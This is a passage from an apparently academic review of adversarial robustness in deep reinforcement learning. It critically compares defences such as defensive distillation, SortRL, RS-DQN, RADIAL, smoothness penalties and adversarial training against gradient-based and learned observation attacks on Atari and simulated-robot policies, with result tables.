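| Momentum iterative method | 40 | 0.01% | 38.78% |
| PGD from a random start | 40 | 0% | 2.22% |

The first two attacks normally start from the unaltered image, while PGD here started from a random point within the budget. All three attacks defeated the ordinary network equally well. PGD removed most of the apparent robustness of the network trained on the new loss. The attacks also differ in other ways, but a gradient that is useless to an attacker at the original image and useful a short distance away would explain the pattern well.

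The CIFAR-10 results were similar. At a budget of 0.04 (about 10/255), accuracy was 41.22% under FGSM and 5.91% under PGD. It was 0.8% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the logits and has no fixed budget. These budgets are much larger than 1/255, and the networks lacked the gradient penalty, so the figures are weak evidence of how robust the Atari students are. But they show that widening the gap can make weak attacks look much weaker than they would on an ordinary network.

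### Whether a wide gap prevents masking

Qu and colleagues anticipate the objection about gradient masking. They reply that a wide prescription gap relieves it, and cite Finlay and Oberman.

The argument they rely on is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest misleading input:

distance ≥ gap / L,

where L is the steepest slope of the gap anywhere. Shrinking the gradient achieves nothing if the gap shrinks along with it, as happens when a network runs at a high temperature and all its probabilities become nearly equal. Finlay and Oberman call this one form of gradient masking, and widening the gap does prevent it.

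The defensive distillation that Carlini and Wagner broke has the opposite problem. It widens the gap by inflating the logits, which makes L much larger. In the earlier example, the lead of 100 − 500δ gives a gap of 1 and a steepest slope of 250, so the formula guarantees a distance of only 0.004. Dividing the logits by 100 narrows the gap to 0.46 but reduces the steepest slope to 2.5, so the guaranteed distance rises to 0.18. The true distance is 0.2 in both cases. Finlay and Oberman likewise argue that as distillation pushes the output towards certainty, L grows without limit and the guaranteed distance shrinks towards zero.

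They also give a version of the limit that uses the gradient at the input instead of the steepest slope anywhere. This version requires a small truncation error as well as a wide gap and a small gradient. They warn that if the truncation error is not small, misleading images may lie nearby even when the other two conditions hold. Their training method addresses this indirectly by penalising the change in the loss between the image and a point a short distance away, as well as the slope at the image. Qu and colleagues' reply relies on the wide gap and small gradient but omits the condition on truncation error, which gradient masking violates.

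### The tests that would settle it

Several of the tests for reinforcement learning defences listed earlier would separate the two explanations, but Qu and colleagues ran none of them. FGSM and JSMA do little to separate them, because both attacks depend on gradients and defensive distillation stopped the standard forms of both.

The most direct test is to repeat PGD at 1/255 on the margin between logits, starting from several random points within the budget. If the Pong student still scored about 20, masking through the softmax would become an unlikely explanation. A score near −21 would mean the student was as vulnerable as its teacher. Reporting how many entries of the gradient are exactly zero would also help, as would reporting how often the attack changes the student's action, because an attack that changes many unimportant actions can leave the same reward as one that changes none.

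An attack that doesn't use gradients would test for other kinds of gradient masking. Square Attack, the random search included in AutoAttack, uses 5,000 queries per image. An episode of 2,000 decisions would therefore take 10 million runs of a small network, which is feasible. Raising the perturbation limit well beyond 3/255, until the student fails, would also help test for masking.

The comparison with the teacher also needs a better control. The student has a different architecture and training procedure, and it is trained to output action probabilities. Any of these differences might affect PGD. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) reports that a policy trained with A3C, an algorithm that learns action probabilities directly, withstood PGD at 1/255 without any robust training. It matched or outperformed SA-DQN and RS-DQN, while undefended deep Q-networks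 did terribly. A second student with the same architecture as the first, distilled with an ordinary loss, would show how much of the improvement comes from the new loss. Perturbations computed on this second student would also make a good transfer attack.

In an experiment in the first version of the paper, Qu and colleagues varied β, the weight of the gradient penalty, and found that the students were consistently robust to PGD only when β was above zero. Distillation with the gap loss alone is therefore not enough. The penalty could work by making the student smoother or by making its gradients less useful to the attack, and the experiment does not show which. Very large values of β reduced the reward even without an attack.

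A defence that passes all these tests may still fail against attackers that plan ahead. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that policies trained for smoothness by other methods were not robust enough against stronger attacks.

A literature search found no independent attack on adversary-agnostic distillation. Two of the surveys discussed earlier, *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the method under defensive distillation and repeat its theoretical conclusion that the loss produces robust policies. Neither mentions that the proof ignores the truncation error.

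## Distillation combined with adversarial or provable training

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends combining defensive distillation with other protection, such as adversarial training. Researchers had already built similar combinations using policy distillation, training the student to resist perturbed observations while it copies its teacher. Some attack the student during training, while others compute a limit on how far any permitted perturbation could move its output. A valid limit holds even when vanishing gradients mislead an attack.

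### Why the student is a separate network

Mirman, Fischer and Vechev (2018), in *Distilled Agent DQN for Provable Adversarial Robustness*, attacked deep Q-networks during training. A simple attack kept the networks from learning their task and could fool them even when they trained with defences commonly used for image classifiers. Mirman and colleagues therefore proposed DadQN, which adds a distilled student to the Q-network so that stronger defences, including provable ones, can be used.

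Defences for classifiers rely on labels that stay correct when the input is altered, as when an altered image of a 7 still has the label 7. A Q-network, by contrast, partly computes its own training targets, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), so an error in its estimate for one state spreads to its estimates for the states that lead there.

Suppose two actions are worth 1.05 and 1.03, and a robustness term in the loss requires a gap of 0.5 between them. Training can meet this requirement by raising the higher estimate to 1.53. With γ = 0.99, the target for the previous state then rises by about 0.48, even though the task has not changed. A student's outputs only have to rank the actions, so training can widen the gap between them without distorting any target. The Q-network still learns values with its ordinary loss.

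When Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) added a gap-widening loss to the usual Q-learning loss in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, the network overestimated its Q-values and training became unstable. They moved the gap loss to a second network that imitates the first.

A separate student is not always necessary, though. Zhang and colleagues added their sensitivity penalty directly to a Q-network. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) found that deep Q-networks could recover from intermittent attacks during training, and that the resulting policies resisted later attacks better. The pauses between attacks may explain why these networks learned when those of Mirman and colleagues did not.

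### The worst-case distillation loss

Ordinary policy distillation penalises the student for disagreeing with the teacher about the same observation. The robust version penalises the largest disagreement that an attacker could cause:

L(s) = max over ŝ in B(s) of D( π_T(· | s), π_S(· | ŝ) ).

The teacher π_T receives the true state s, and the student π_S receives the perturbed observation ŝ. D measures their disagreement, for example by cross-entropy. Finding the exact maximum of D is impractical for most networks, so designers either search for it with PGD or compute an upper bound.

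PGD can only underestimate the maximum, so a weak search has the same drawback here as in a sensitivity penalty. An upper bound is safer because it is never below the true maximum.

The simplest way to compute provable bounds on a network's outputs is interval bound propagation, which tracks a range for the value of every unit. If a layer's inputs have centres c and can each move by up to r, a linear layer with weights W and biases b gives outputs that have centres Wc + b and can move by up to |W|r. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero, so any negative end of its input range becomes zero.

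For example, suppose a student reads two numbers, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and the preferred action leads the other by

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5).

With ε = 0.1, the first unit lies between 0 and 0.4 and the second between 0.1 and 0.5. The lead is therefore at least 0.1, which proves that no permitted perturbation changes the action. The true minimum is 0.3, but the calculation gives a lower bound because it lets x₂ be high in one unit and low in the other. At ε = 0.15 the bound falls to 0 and no longer proves that the action is safe, although the true minimum is 0.2. This gap grows over many layers, so a student may have to perform worse to satisfy a bound that overstates the effect of perturbations.

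To train on these ranges, the designer gives the teacher's preferred action its lowest possible logit and every other action its highest, then computes the cross-entropy from these logits.

### Robust Student-DQN

Fischer, Mirman and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a student network and a Q-network side by side in a system called RS-DQN. The student chooses the actions, and the Q-network learns values from the resulting experience. Attacks during training therefore target the robust student, and the student trains in the situations its own actions create. Fischer and colleagues combined RS-DQN with both adversarial and provable training, and did not regard distillation as a defence by itself.

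The scores below come from a later comparison by Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*. The attack could change each pixel by up to about 1/255. PGD took 4 steps against RS-DQN and 10 against the undefended network.

| Game | Undefended DQN, no attack | Undefended DQN, PGD | RS-DQN, no attack | RS-DQN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
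| Freeway | 33.9 | 0 | 32.9 | 32.5 |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 19.7 | 18.1 |
| Bank Heist | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 238.7 | 190.7 |
| Road Runner | 43,390 | 0 | 12,107 | 5,753 |

RS-DQN's low scores without an attack in Bank Heist and Road Runner could be due to robust training lowering performance, a weaker Q-network or both, because the two networks come from separate training runs. Four-step PGD is also a weak test for a student that may have trained against the same kind of search.

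### Limiting sensitivity through the architecture

Nie and colleagues built the student in their own system, SortRL, from layers that cannot amplify a perturbation, so most of the network needs neither attacks nor interval bounds. These layers are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, meaning that changing each input by at most ε changes each output by at most ε, and a chain of such layers has the same property.

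Each unit in a SortRL layer adds its own learned bias to every input, takes absolute values and sorts them from largest to smallest, v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ …. Its output is

0.7 · v₁ + 0.21 · v₂ + 0.063 · v₃ + …,

with each weight 0.3 times the one before. Adding a bias doesn't change the distance between two inputs, and neither absolute values nor sorting can increase the largest difference. The weights are fixed and add up to no more than 1, so the output cannot move further than the inputs did.

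Suppose the student scores three actions at 0.62, 0.50 and 0.31, and an attacker with budget ε can change each score by at most ε. The attacker can then narrow the gap between the top two scores by at most 2ε, so the choice is safe as long as 2ε is less than the margin of 0.12. This guarantees a radius of 0.06, or about 15/255. The nearest observation that changes the choice may be much further away.

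SortRL needs a student for a different reason from RS-DQN. Its units' outputs are never negative, so positive offsets build up from layer to layer unless the network subtracts each layer's average. During reinforcement learning, that average keeps drifting as the policy reaches new situations. Distillation avoids this drift by training on a fixed set of recordings. For the video games, Nie and colleagues recorded 100,000 observations from an ordinary teacher, each with the teacher's action. The student learns to copy the actions, and where it already agrees with the teacher, a second loss term widens the margin until it exceeds 2.2 times the chosen budget.

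A 1-Lipschitz network cannot scale up its scores, so the training loss multiplies them by a learned constant before applying softmax. This constant acts as a temperature, but the margin is calculated without it, so it cannot make the network look more robust than it is.

### SortRL's results

Nie and colleagues tested the students with 10-step PGD. The last column gives the share of actions in unattacked play that, by their calculation, no perturbation of 1/255 could change.

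| Game | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 5/255 | Certified actions, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 | 33.8 | 33.9 | 99.94% |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Bank Heist | 1,323.8 | 1,325.6 | 1,317.8 | 99.69% |
| Road Runner | 43,697 | 44,596 | 40,905 | 99.98% |

Unlike RS-DQN, these students played about as well as an undefended network. Nie and colleagues also tested larger attack budgets, using 30-step PGD and several versions of FGSM. At 15/255, SortRL still scored 1,193.8 in Bank Heist and 32,433 in Road Runner. The best competing method, which trained against attacks of gradually increasing strength, scored 961.5 and 25,325. That method did better than SortRL in Road Runner at 5/255, scoring 42,490 to SortRL's 39,924.

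The shares of certified actions are stronger evidence than the scores, but they do not guarantee the reward. In Bank Heist, 0.31% of actions lack a guarantee, or about 6 in an episode of 2,000 decisions. If an attacker changed one of them, the game could enter states that the calculation never covered.

The network used for the video games also weakens the guarantee. Nie and colleagues added two ordinary linear layers after the six Lipschitz layers to make the student more expressive, and the half-margin rule does not hold for such layers in general. A layer that multiplied every score by 10 would widen the margin tenfold without moving the nearest harmful observation, just as logit inflation did in defensive distillation. Nie and colleagues used interval bounds to keep the linear layers robust, and such bounds would account for this scaling because the ranges would also grow tenfold. But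 their formula for the certified share is the plain margin test, so if the percentages come from that test alone, they are not necessarily certificates.

For perturbations above 1/255, the only published evidence comes from gradient-based attacks, which this architecture could hinder. Each unit depends mostly on its few largest entries, so the gradient contains little information about pixels that would matter only under a larger change. Nie and colleagues used a smoother approximation of the maximum during training because the exact one is hard to optimise. An attacker could do the same, as in BPDA, but the paper doesn't report such an attack.

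The student's results in Jumper, a game with randomly generated levels, look particularly suspicious. On its training levels, it scored 9.10 without an attack and the same 9.10 at every attack budget from 1/255 to 40/255, which is 16% of the full brightness range. An undefended policy fell from 8.69 to 3.42 at 5/255. The student may be that robust, but a larger budget that does no more damage is one of the warning signs listed earlier. Replaying recorded observations would show whether the student can fail at all. Reporting certified shares at the larger budgets would also help, and would require no search if the bounds are sound.

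### What the distillation contributes

SortRL's robustness seems to come from the student's architecture and margin loss, while the teacher mainly affects the student's skill. Copying an ordinary teacher does not by itself explain the robustness, because undefended networks of the same type as SortRL's teachers collapsed under the same attacks. Nie and colleagues also trained a Bank Heist student on a teacher that was already fairly robust. At 5/255, the teacher's score fell from 1,349.5 to 1,182.5, while the student's barely changed, from 1,342.8 to 1,341.1. The student of an ordinary teacher scored almost as high, at 1,317.8. Separating the effects of architecture and loss would require testing an ordinary network distilled with the same margin loss and a Lipschitz network distilled without it.

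Distillation can also do harm. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, compared ways of training four simulated robots that share one policy and must reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid without blocking each other. Every version used the same network. The smoothness loss rewards a policy for keeping its preferred action when noise disturbs the observation. The figures are percentages of robots that reached their goals, and the 21 test settings include gradient attacks and random sensor faults.

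| Training | No attack | Average of 21 settings | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
| Adversarial | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
| Adversarial, then distillation with the smoothness loss | 57.5 | 61.4 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial, then more reinforcement learning with the smoothness loss | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |

The distilled student was the smoothest of the four by Ahmed's measure and the worst at the task. Ahmed attributes this poor performance to the student learning only from the teacher's trajectories and then reaching situations the teacher had never met. That is plausible, but SortRL's students also learned from their teachers' trajectories, and their performance did not collapse. The smoothness loss may also have contributed. Ahmed found that giving it too much weight during reinforcement learning made the policy stop exploring, and the distilled student had no reward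 to correct its behaviour on the task.

Ahmed's worst-case figures are less reliable than the scores without an attack. Ahmed attributes the ordinary policy's fall to 2.5% to single-step FGSM at a budget of 0.20, but 10-step PGD at the same budget left it at 72.5%, even taking the worst result from five random starts. A single-step attack doing more damage than an iterative one is another of the warning signs, so the PGD results probably overstate the robustness of all the policies. The distilled student's failure without an attacker doesn't depend on these attack results.

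RS-DQN avoids the problem of unfamiliar situations by letting the student act during training. In CAMP, by Wang and colleagues, two networks take turns controlling the agent, so training also includes states that the student reaches by itself. They report up to twice the guaranteed return of policies simply trained on noisy observations. The guarantees come from averaging over noise. The comparison measures the combined effect of the gap loss and the imitation.

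*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) also copies an expert into a network of limited sensitivity. It splits the student's worst-case shortfall against the expert into the error from imperfect imitation and the further loss that an attacker can cause. A stricter limit on sensitivity reduces the loss from attacks but can increase the imitation error, because the student may be unable to change its action as sharply as the expert does. This could explain why SortRL's students scored slightly below their teachers without an attack in two simple control tasks, driving a car out of a valley and landing a spacecraft.

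## Penalties that make a policy change little with its input

Designers can also make a policy smooth while it learns its task, without a teacher, by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows with how far a perturbation within the budget could move the policy's output. Several policies trained this way seemed robust when their designers first tested them, mostly on simulated robots. Researchers later ran newer, stronger attackers against the same defences at the same budgets, so comparing the results shows how much of the robustness survived.

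### What each penalty limits

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, mainly wanted robots to learn from less data. Physical systems tend to change smoothly, so similar states should call for similar actions, and ruling out jagged policies leaves fewer to search through. Their penalty, averaged over the states the policy visits, is

max over ŝ in B(s) of D( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) ),

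where D measures the difference between the two outputs. If the policy outputs one definite action, D is the squared distance between the two actions. If it draws the action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ, D is ‖μ(s) − μ(ŝ)‖²/σ². Training also adjusts σ, and doubling it cuts the penalty to a quarter without making the mean any smoother. The extra randomness would usually cost reward, which limits this shortcut.

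Training searches for the worst ŝ with ten steps of projected gradient ascent. In two simulated robot tasks, Shen and colleagues tested the policies with random noise and with an attack that maximises D by the same kind of ten-step search. Reward fell more slowly than it did for undefended policies. But that attack could only show whether training had reduced D, the quantity it penalised, so an attacker with a different goal might still have done a lot of damage.

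Zhang and colleagues derived almost the same penalty from their bound on lost value and called it a state-adversarial regularizer. For policies with normally distributed actions, it differs from the one above only by a constant factor. They handled the maximum more carefully. The distance between the two outputs reaches its minimum of zero at ŝ = s, so its gradient there is zero and a gradient search that starts at the true observation never moves. To address this, they tried Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to the gradient steps, and convex relaxation, a family of methods that includes the interval bounds described earlier and computes an upper limit on the distance.

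For a deep Q-network, the penalty is

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c },

where a* is the preferred action in the true state and c is a small positive constant. The penalty stops falling once a* leads every other action by c under every permitted perturbation. Unlike the gap loss in adversary-agnostic distillation, it therefore gives the network no reason to keep pushing its outputs apart.

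Training with PGD estimates the maximum from below, while training with convex relaxation estimates it from above, and this difference affects what the designer can prove afterwards. In Pong, networks trained with each method scored a perfect 21 under 10-step PGD at 1/255. Output bounds proved that no permitted perturbation could change any action of the network trained with convex relaxation, but they proved this for none of the PGD-trained network's actions. A failed proof doesn't mean the actions are vulnerable, but the PGD-trained network's perfect score was measured only under an attack much like the one it trained against.

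Both penalties treat every change of action as equally bad. RADIAL, the method in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, also considers how much a change would cost. For a deep Q-network, interval bounds give a range for each action's Q-value. If the agent took action a, the penalty for each rival action y is

[ Q(s, a) − Q(s, y) ] · max{ 0, Q_high(y) − Q_low(a) + η },

where η is half the difference in the first bracket, and rivals with a higher Q-value than a count for nothing. Suppose the chosen action is worth 10 and two rivals are worth 9.9 and 4, and an attacker could move each estimate by up to 2. The close rival's range overlaps heavily with the chosen action's, but the penalty is only 0.1 × 3.95 ≈ 0.4, because confusing the two would hardly matter. The poor rival's range does not overlap at all, yet it still incurs a penalty of 6 × 1 = 6 because the safety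 margin η is so wide.

For continuous actions, RADIAL changes the loss of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The new loss uses the lowest probability an attacker could cause for each action that turned out better than average, and the highest for each that turned out worse. This makes it an upper bound on the training loss under attack.

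### Smoothing against chatter

Engineers also smooth policies for mechanical reasons. A learned controller often chatters, switching rapidly between opposing commands, which wastes energy and wears out motors. CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness) penalises the difference between consecutive actions, and the difference between the action for an observation and the action for a randomly shifted copy of it. LipsNet uses the network's architecture to limit how sensitive the policy is to its input, and the limit can vary from state to state. Both methods were designed to handle sensor noise rather than an attacker.

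Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, identify and correct three problems that made an earlier penalty on local sensitivity smooth policies less than its theory implied. They trained a policy for a four-legged robot in simulation and ran it on real hardware, where the robot moved smoothly, used energy efficiently and coped with sudden changes in its commanded speed. This robustness is useful, but it does not show that the policy would withstand an attack on its observations.

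Random noise is a poor substitute for an attacker when testing a controller, because it rarely pushes all the inputs in the most harmful combination of directions. In one test described below, an undefended walking robot kept 67% of its reward under random noise and 18% under the strongest attack, with the same limit on the size of the input changes.

### Changing the action and costing reward

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues also introduced two attacks for continuous actions. Maximal action difference looks for the permitted observation that moves the policy's output furthest, by maximising

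‖μ(ŝ) − μ(s)‖²/σ².

The smoothness penalties minimise this quantity, up to a constant factor, so they should look best against this attack.

A large change in action need not be harmful. Suppose the pendulum is upright, the policy's chosen action is to apply no force, and an attacker can shift the force by up to 1 newton either way. Pushes left and right are equally large changes, so an attacker that only maximises the change might push left at one step and right at the next, and the pushes would largely cancel. An attacker that pushed left by half a newton at every step could tip the pole over. In some of RADIAL's own tests, the attack raised the reward. In CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels, a RADIAL policy scored 7.12 without an attack and 7.34 under PGD at 5/255. According to the paper, PGD only changes the policy's original actions, which may not have been the best ones.

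Robust Sarsa, the other attack, aims at reward. The attacker watches the finished policy act and trains a network Q(s, a) to predict the total reward that follows each action. It then searches for an observation that leads the policy to a low-value action:

sᵏ⁺¹ = Π( sᵏ − η · ∇Q( s, π(sᵏ) ) ),

where the gradient is with respect to sᵏ. The true state s stays fixed inside Q, because that is where the action will take effect. An earlier attack had put the false observation there as well, and Zhang and colleagues found that correcting this made it more successful. They also penalise Q for changing sharply when the action changes slightly, since a jagged Q would point the search in unhelpful directions.

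The predictions come from play without an attacker, so Robust Sarsa chooses each perturbation as if it were the last and cannot plan a sequence of small errors that add up.

The reward under attack is only an upper limit on the worst case, so the RADIAL paper also proposes a pessimistic measure, the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, output bounds give a set that includes every action an attacker could cause, and the policy takes the action it rates lowest in that set. This does not give a strict lower limit, because a bad action now might lead to a better position later. Trying every possible sequence of actions would give a strict limit, but the number of sequences grows exponentially. In a short version of the game Freeway, the greedy and exhaustive measures agreed in every episode at three budgets and in 37 of 40 episodes at two others.

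In Road Runner, a deep Q-network trained with the state-adversarial penalty scored 44,300 under PGD at 1/255 but 0 by the greedy measure. The bounds could certify only 60% of its actions, so the zero may only reflect loose bounds, and the true worst-case score could be almost anywhere between 0 and 44,300. The RADIAL network scored about 45,000 by both measures, which is much better evidence of robustness.

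### Attackers that learn

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained the attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker's network takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation, which is then clipped to the budget. The attacker needs no gradients from the victim, so vanishing gradients cannot stop it.

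Planning made the attack much stronger. An undefended policy for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, earned a total reward of 5687 without an attack and 268 under robust Sarsa, which brought the robot roughly to a standstill. The learned attacker made the robot walk backwards, for a total of −872.

This attacker has to choose as many numbers as the observation contains, which is 111 for Ant and 28,224 for an Atari game. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) splits the job between a "director" and an "actor". The director, trained by reinforcement learning, picks a target action for the victim. The actor, which does not learn, then uses the victim's gradients to find a permitted observation that brings the victim's action as close to that target as possible. The director chooses only 8 numbers for Ant and one of at most 18 actions for an Atari game.

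In Pong, when each pixel could change by at most 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness level, the learned attacker of 2021 barely affected an undefended policy, which still scored 20. The director and actor reduced the policy's score to −21, the lowest possible. An attack that only tried to prevent the policy's preferred action lowered the score no further than −14.

Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director yields the strongest attacker within the budget, assuming that the actor solves its part exactly. In practice the actor takes gradient steps, which could fail against a policy with masked gradients. A tester therefore needs both this attacker, which searches more efficiently, and the other one, which doesn't depend on gradients.

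### The same policies under each attack

Sun and colleagues attacked four kinds of PPO policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Walker2d, a two-legged one. The attacks could change each normalised reading by up to 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. "Penalty" refers to the state-adversarial regularizer. The policy in the next row used the penalty and a network with memory, and trained against the learned attacker. The last policy trained against the director and actor. All figures are average rewards over 50 episodes.

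| Policy | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hopper** | | | | | | |
| Undefended | 3167 | 2101 | 1410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Penalty | 3705 | 2710 | 2652 | 1130 | 1076 | 856 |
| Trained against learned attacker | 3291 | 3165 | 2814 | 2244 | 1772 | 1232 |
| Trained against director and actor | 3449 | 3325 | 3145 | 3002 | 1529 | 2521 |
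| **Walker2d** | | | | | | |
| Undefended | 4472 | 3007 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 | 804 |
| Penalty | 4487 | 4867 | 3668 | 3808 | 2908 | 1042 |
| Trained against learned attacker | 3842 | 3927 | 3836 | 3239 | 3663 | 1224 |
| Trained against director and actor | 4178 | 4129 | 4024 | 3966 | 3450 | 2248 |

Under the maximal action difference attack, the policy trained with the penalty kept 72% of its clean reward in Hopper and 82% in Walker2d. Under the director and actor attack, it kept 23% in both. In Hopper, it still earned about five times as much reward as the undefended policy under the director and actor attack, a difference of 696. In Walker2d, it earned 2472 more than the undefended policy under robust Sarsa and 1822 more under the learned attacker, but only 238 more under the director and actor, so testing with robust Sarsa alone would have made the defence look largely successful.

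How much the penalty helps also depends on the robot. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the reward never fell below 2512 with the penalty, while the undefended policy's reward fell to −660. But the penalty roughly halved the clean reward, from 7117 to 3632. In Ant, both policies had negative rewards under the director and actor attack, −1296 with the penalty and −2580 without it.

Policies trained against one attack could still be vulnerable to another. The Walker2d policy trained against the learned attacker kept 95% of its reward under that attacker but only 32% under the director and actor. The Hopper policy in the last row earned 2521 under the attack it had trained against but 1529 under the older one. In that case, an attack without access to gradients did more damage than one that used them, which is a warning sign of gradient masking, but may also simply mean that the policy had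 learned to handle the attack it trained against.

### Training against a learned attacker

Simply attacking a policy during training often fails. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the Hopper policy on half its training steps, it earned a reward of only 174 even without an attacker. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* traces the difficulty to attack strength. An attack that is too strong can make the task impossible and leave the policy nothing to learn from, while one that is too weak produces no real robustness.

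Zhang and colleagues (2021) alternated between training the policy and training the attacker, holding the other fixed each time, a method they call alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The attacker starts untrained, so its attacks become stronger as the policy becomes more capable.

A small example illustrates why smoothness may not be enough. An agent crosses a grid to reach a target while avoiding traps, and the attacker may show it a neighbouring cell instead of its own. The agent looks up its actions in a table, so a jagged neural network cannot be at fault, yet the attacker can still make it walk into a trap repeatedly. A smoother table would give the same action in neighbouring cells, which would not help the agent steer around a trap. A policy that remembered its earlier observations and actions could work out the agent's true position, and it earned close to the full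 reward.

This suggests that a defended policy needs memory as well as smoothness, and the robot experiments support that. The figures below are the lowest average rewards under six types of attack, measured before the director-actor attack was developed. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies with each method and reported the one with median robustness.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
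|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, no memory | 1076 | 2908 | 2511 | 3028 |
| ATLA, no memory | 976 | 2213 | 33 | 2170 |
| ATLA with memory | 1224 | 3219 | 716 | 2485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 1772 | 3239 | 3765 | 4806 |

Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA without memory outperformed the penalty in Hopper and Walker2d, but in their figures the penalty did better in both. Memory without ATLA did not help much either. An ordinary policy with memory fell to 784 in Hopper and −886 in HalfCheetah. ATLA with memory was the best in every task.

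In Hopper, the penalty alone was less robust than the combined method at every weight tested, and the largest weight reduced the clean reward to 1436.

### Two thousand attackers

A learned attacker's strength depends on its training, including settings such as the learning rate. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, one defended Ant policy earned 4710 against an attacker trained with one standard algorithm and 1738 against an attacker trained with another. The best defence in that comparison, which simulates a worst-case attacker while estimating values, earned 6719 without an attack and at least 2757 in each of eight tests with random noise or an attacker. An undefended policy fell from 6583 to −1953. The most damaging attack on the best defence was a fairly simple one guided by value estimates, while the learned attackers left it with at least 3684.

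In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 432 versions of the director and actor with different settings against each of six defences, and picked out the most damaging 5% for each. These sets had little in common, so settings tuned against one defence are a poor guide to attacking another. Earlier studies had used between 30 and about 200 attackers per policy. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 of the three main types: robust Sarsa, the learned attacker of 2021, and the director and actor. For one defence in one task, this takes about 1,400 hours of processor time.

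They also tested each defence without the state-adversarial penalty that earlier work had often added. One of these defences was WocaR, from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022). It trains an extra network to estimate each action's value if an attacker interferes at every later step, then favours actions whose value stays high despite this interference.

The Advis defence uses episodes played without an attack to estimate the reward under attack. It computes the ratio by which an attacker could lower the probability of each good action or raise that of each bad one, then reweights the episode by the product of these ratios. This product becomes useless over a long episode, so Advis works with short stretches. For example, a ratio of 0.9 at each of 100 steps gives a product of about 0.00003.

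*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a second paper by Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), tests combinations of penalties against the same number of attackers. The table gives the clean reward and the lowest reward under any attacker, with the same budgets as before. Each figure is the average of the middle half of the episodes.

| Defence | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, worst | Walker2d, no attack | Walker2d, worst |
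|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 3555 | 1129 | 6129 | 401 |
| RADIAL | 3487 | 859 | 3114 | 543 |
| WocaR | 3317 | 596 | 6403 | 185 |
| ATLA | 3261 | 869 | 6132 | 222 |
| Trained against director and actor | 3106 | 615 | 5781 | 1624 |
| Advis | 2600 | 1569 | 4627 | 2155 |
| RADIAL and penalty | 2877 | 1054 | 4588 | 3977 |
| WocaR and penalty | 3147 | 1151 | 4800 | 4444 |
| RADIAL and penalty as a constraint | 2617 | 1487 | 5585 | 4644 |

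RADIAL shows how misleading an early evaluation can be. Its original tests on simulated robots used only the maximal action difference attack, and at this budget its reward in Hopper fell from 3738 to 3252. Here it fell from 3487 to 859. The comparison is rough because the policies come from different training runs and the simulator versions differ, but the gap is too large to ignore. These tests include no undefended policies, so the table does not show how much any of the defences helped.

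In Walker2d, the average reward against the most damaging 2% of attackers, or any smaller share, was lower with the penalty than with Advis. Against a larger share of attackers, it was higher with the penalty. A tester who tried 30 attackers at random would have a 55% chance of missing the worst 2% altogether, and might conclude that the penalty was the better defence.

Combining penalties raised WocaR's worst result in Walker2d from 185 to 4444. Andam and colleagues offer an explanation based on limits they derive for how much reward an attacker can remove. The limits for RADIAL and WocaR each contain two terms. The first is the quantity the method already optimises. The second is the average change in the policy's output under attack, which neither method controls by itself but which the state-adversarial penalty reduces.

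The "constraint" in the last row replaces the penalty's fixed weight λ with one that changes during training. The designer chooses how much loss to tolerate, such as 20% of the clean reward. After each round,

λ ← max{ 0, λ + ν · (estimated limit on the loss − tolerated loss) },

where ν is a small step size. The weight rises while the estimated loss is too high and falls once it is acceptable.

Losses can exceed the tolerance. In Hopper, the tolerance was 20%, but the worst attacker removed 43% of the reward. This is partly because training leaves out some terms of the limit and estimates others from recent episodes. The limit is also extremely loose. In the simplest version, which uses only the state-adversarial penalty, a 20% tolerance would require an average total variation distance of at most 0.001 when the discount factor is 0.99. Few useful policies could meet that, so λ probably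 rises for most of training. If so, the method may work mainly because it applies the penalty gently at first and more heavily later.

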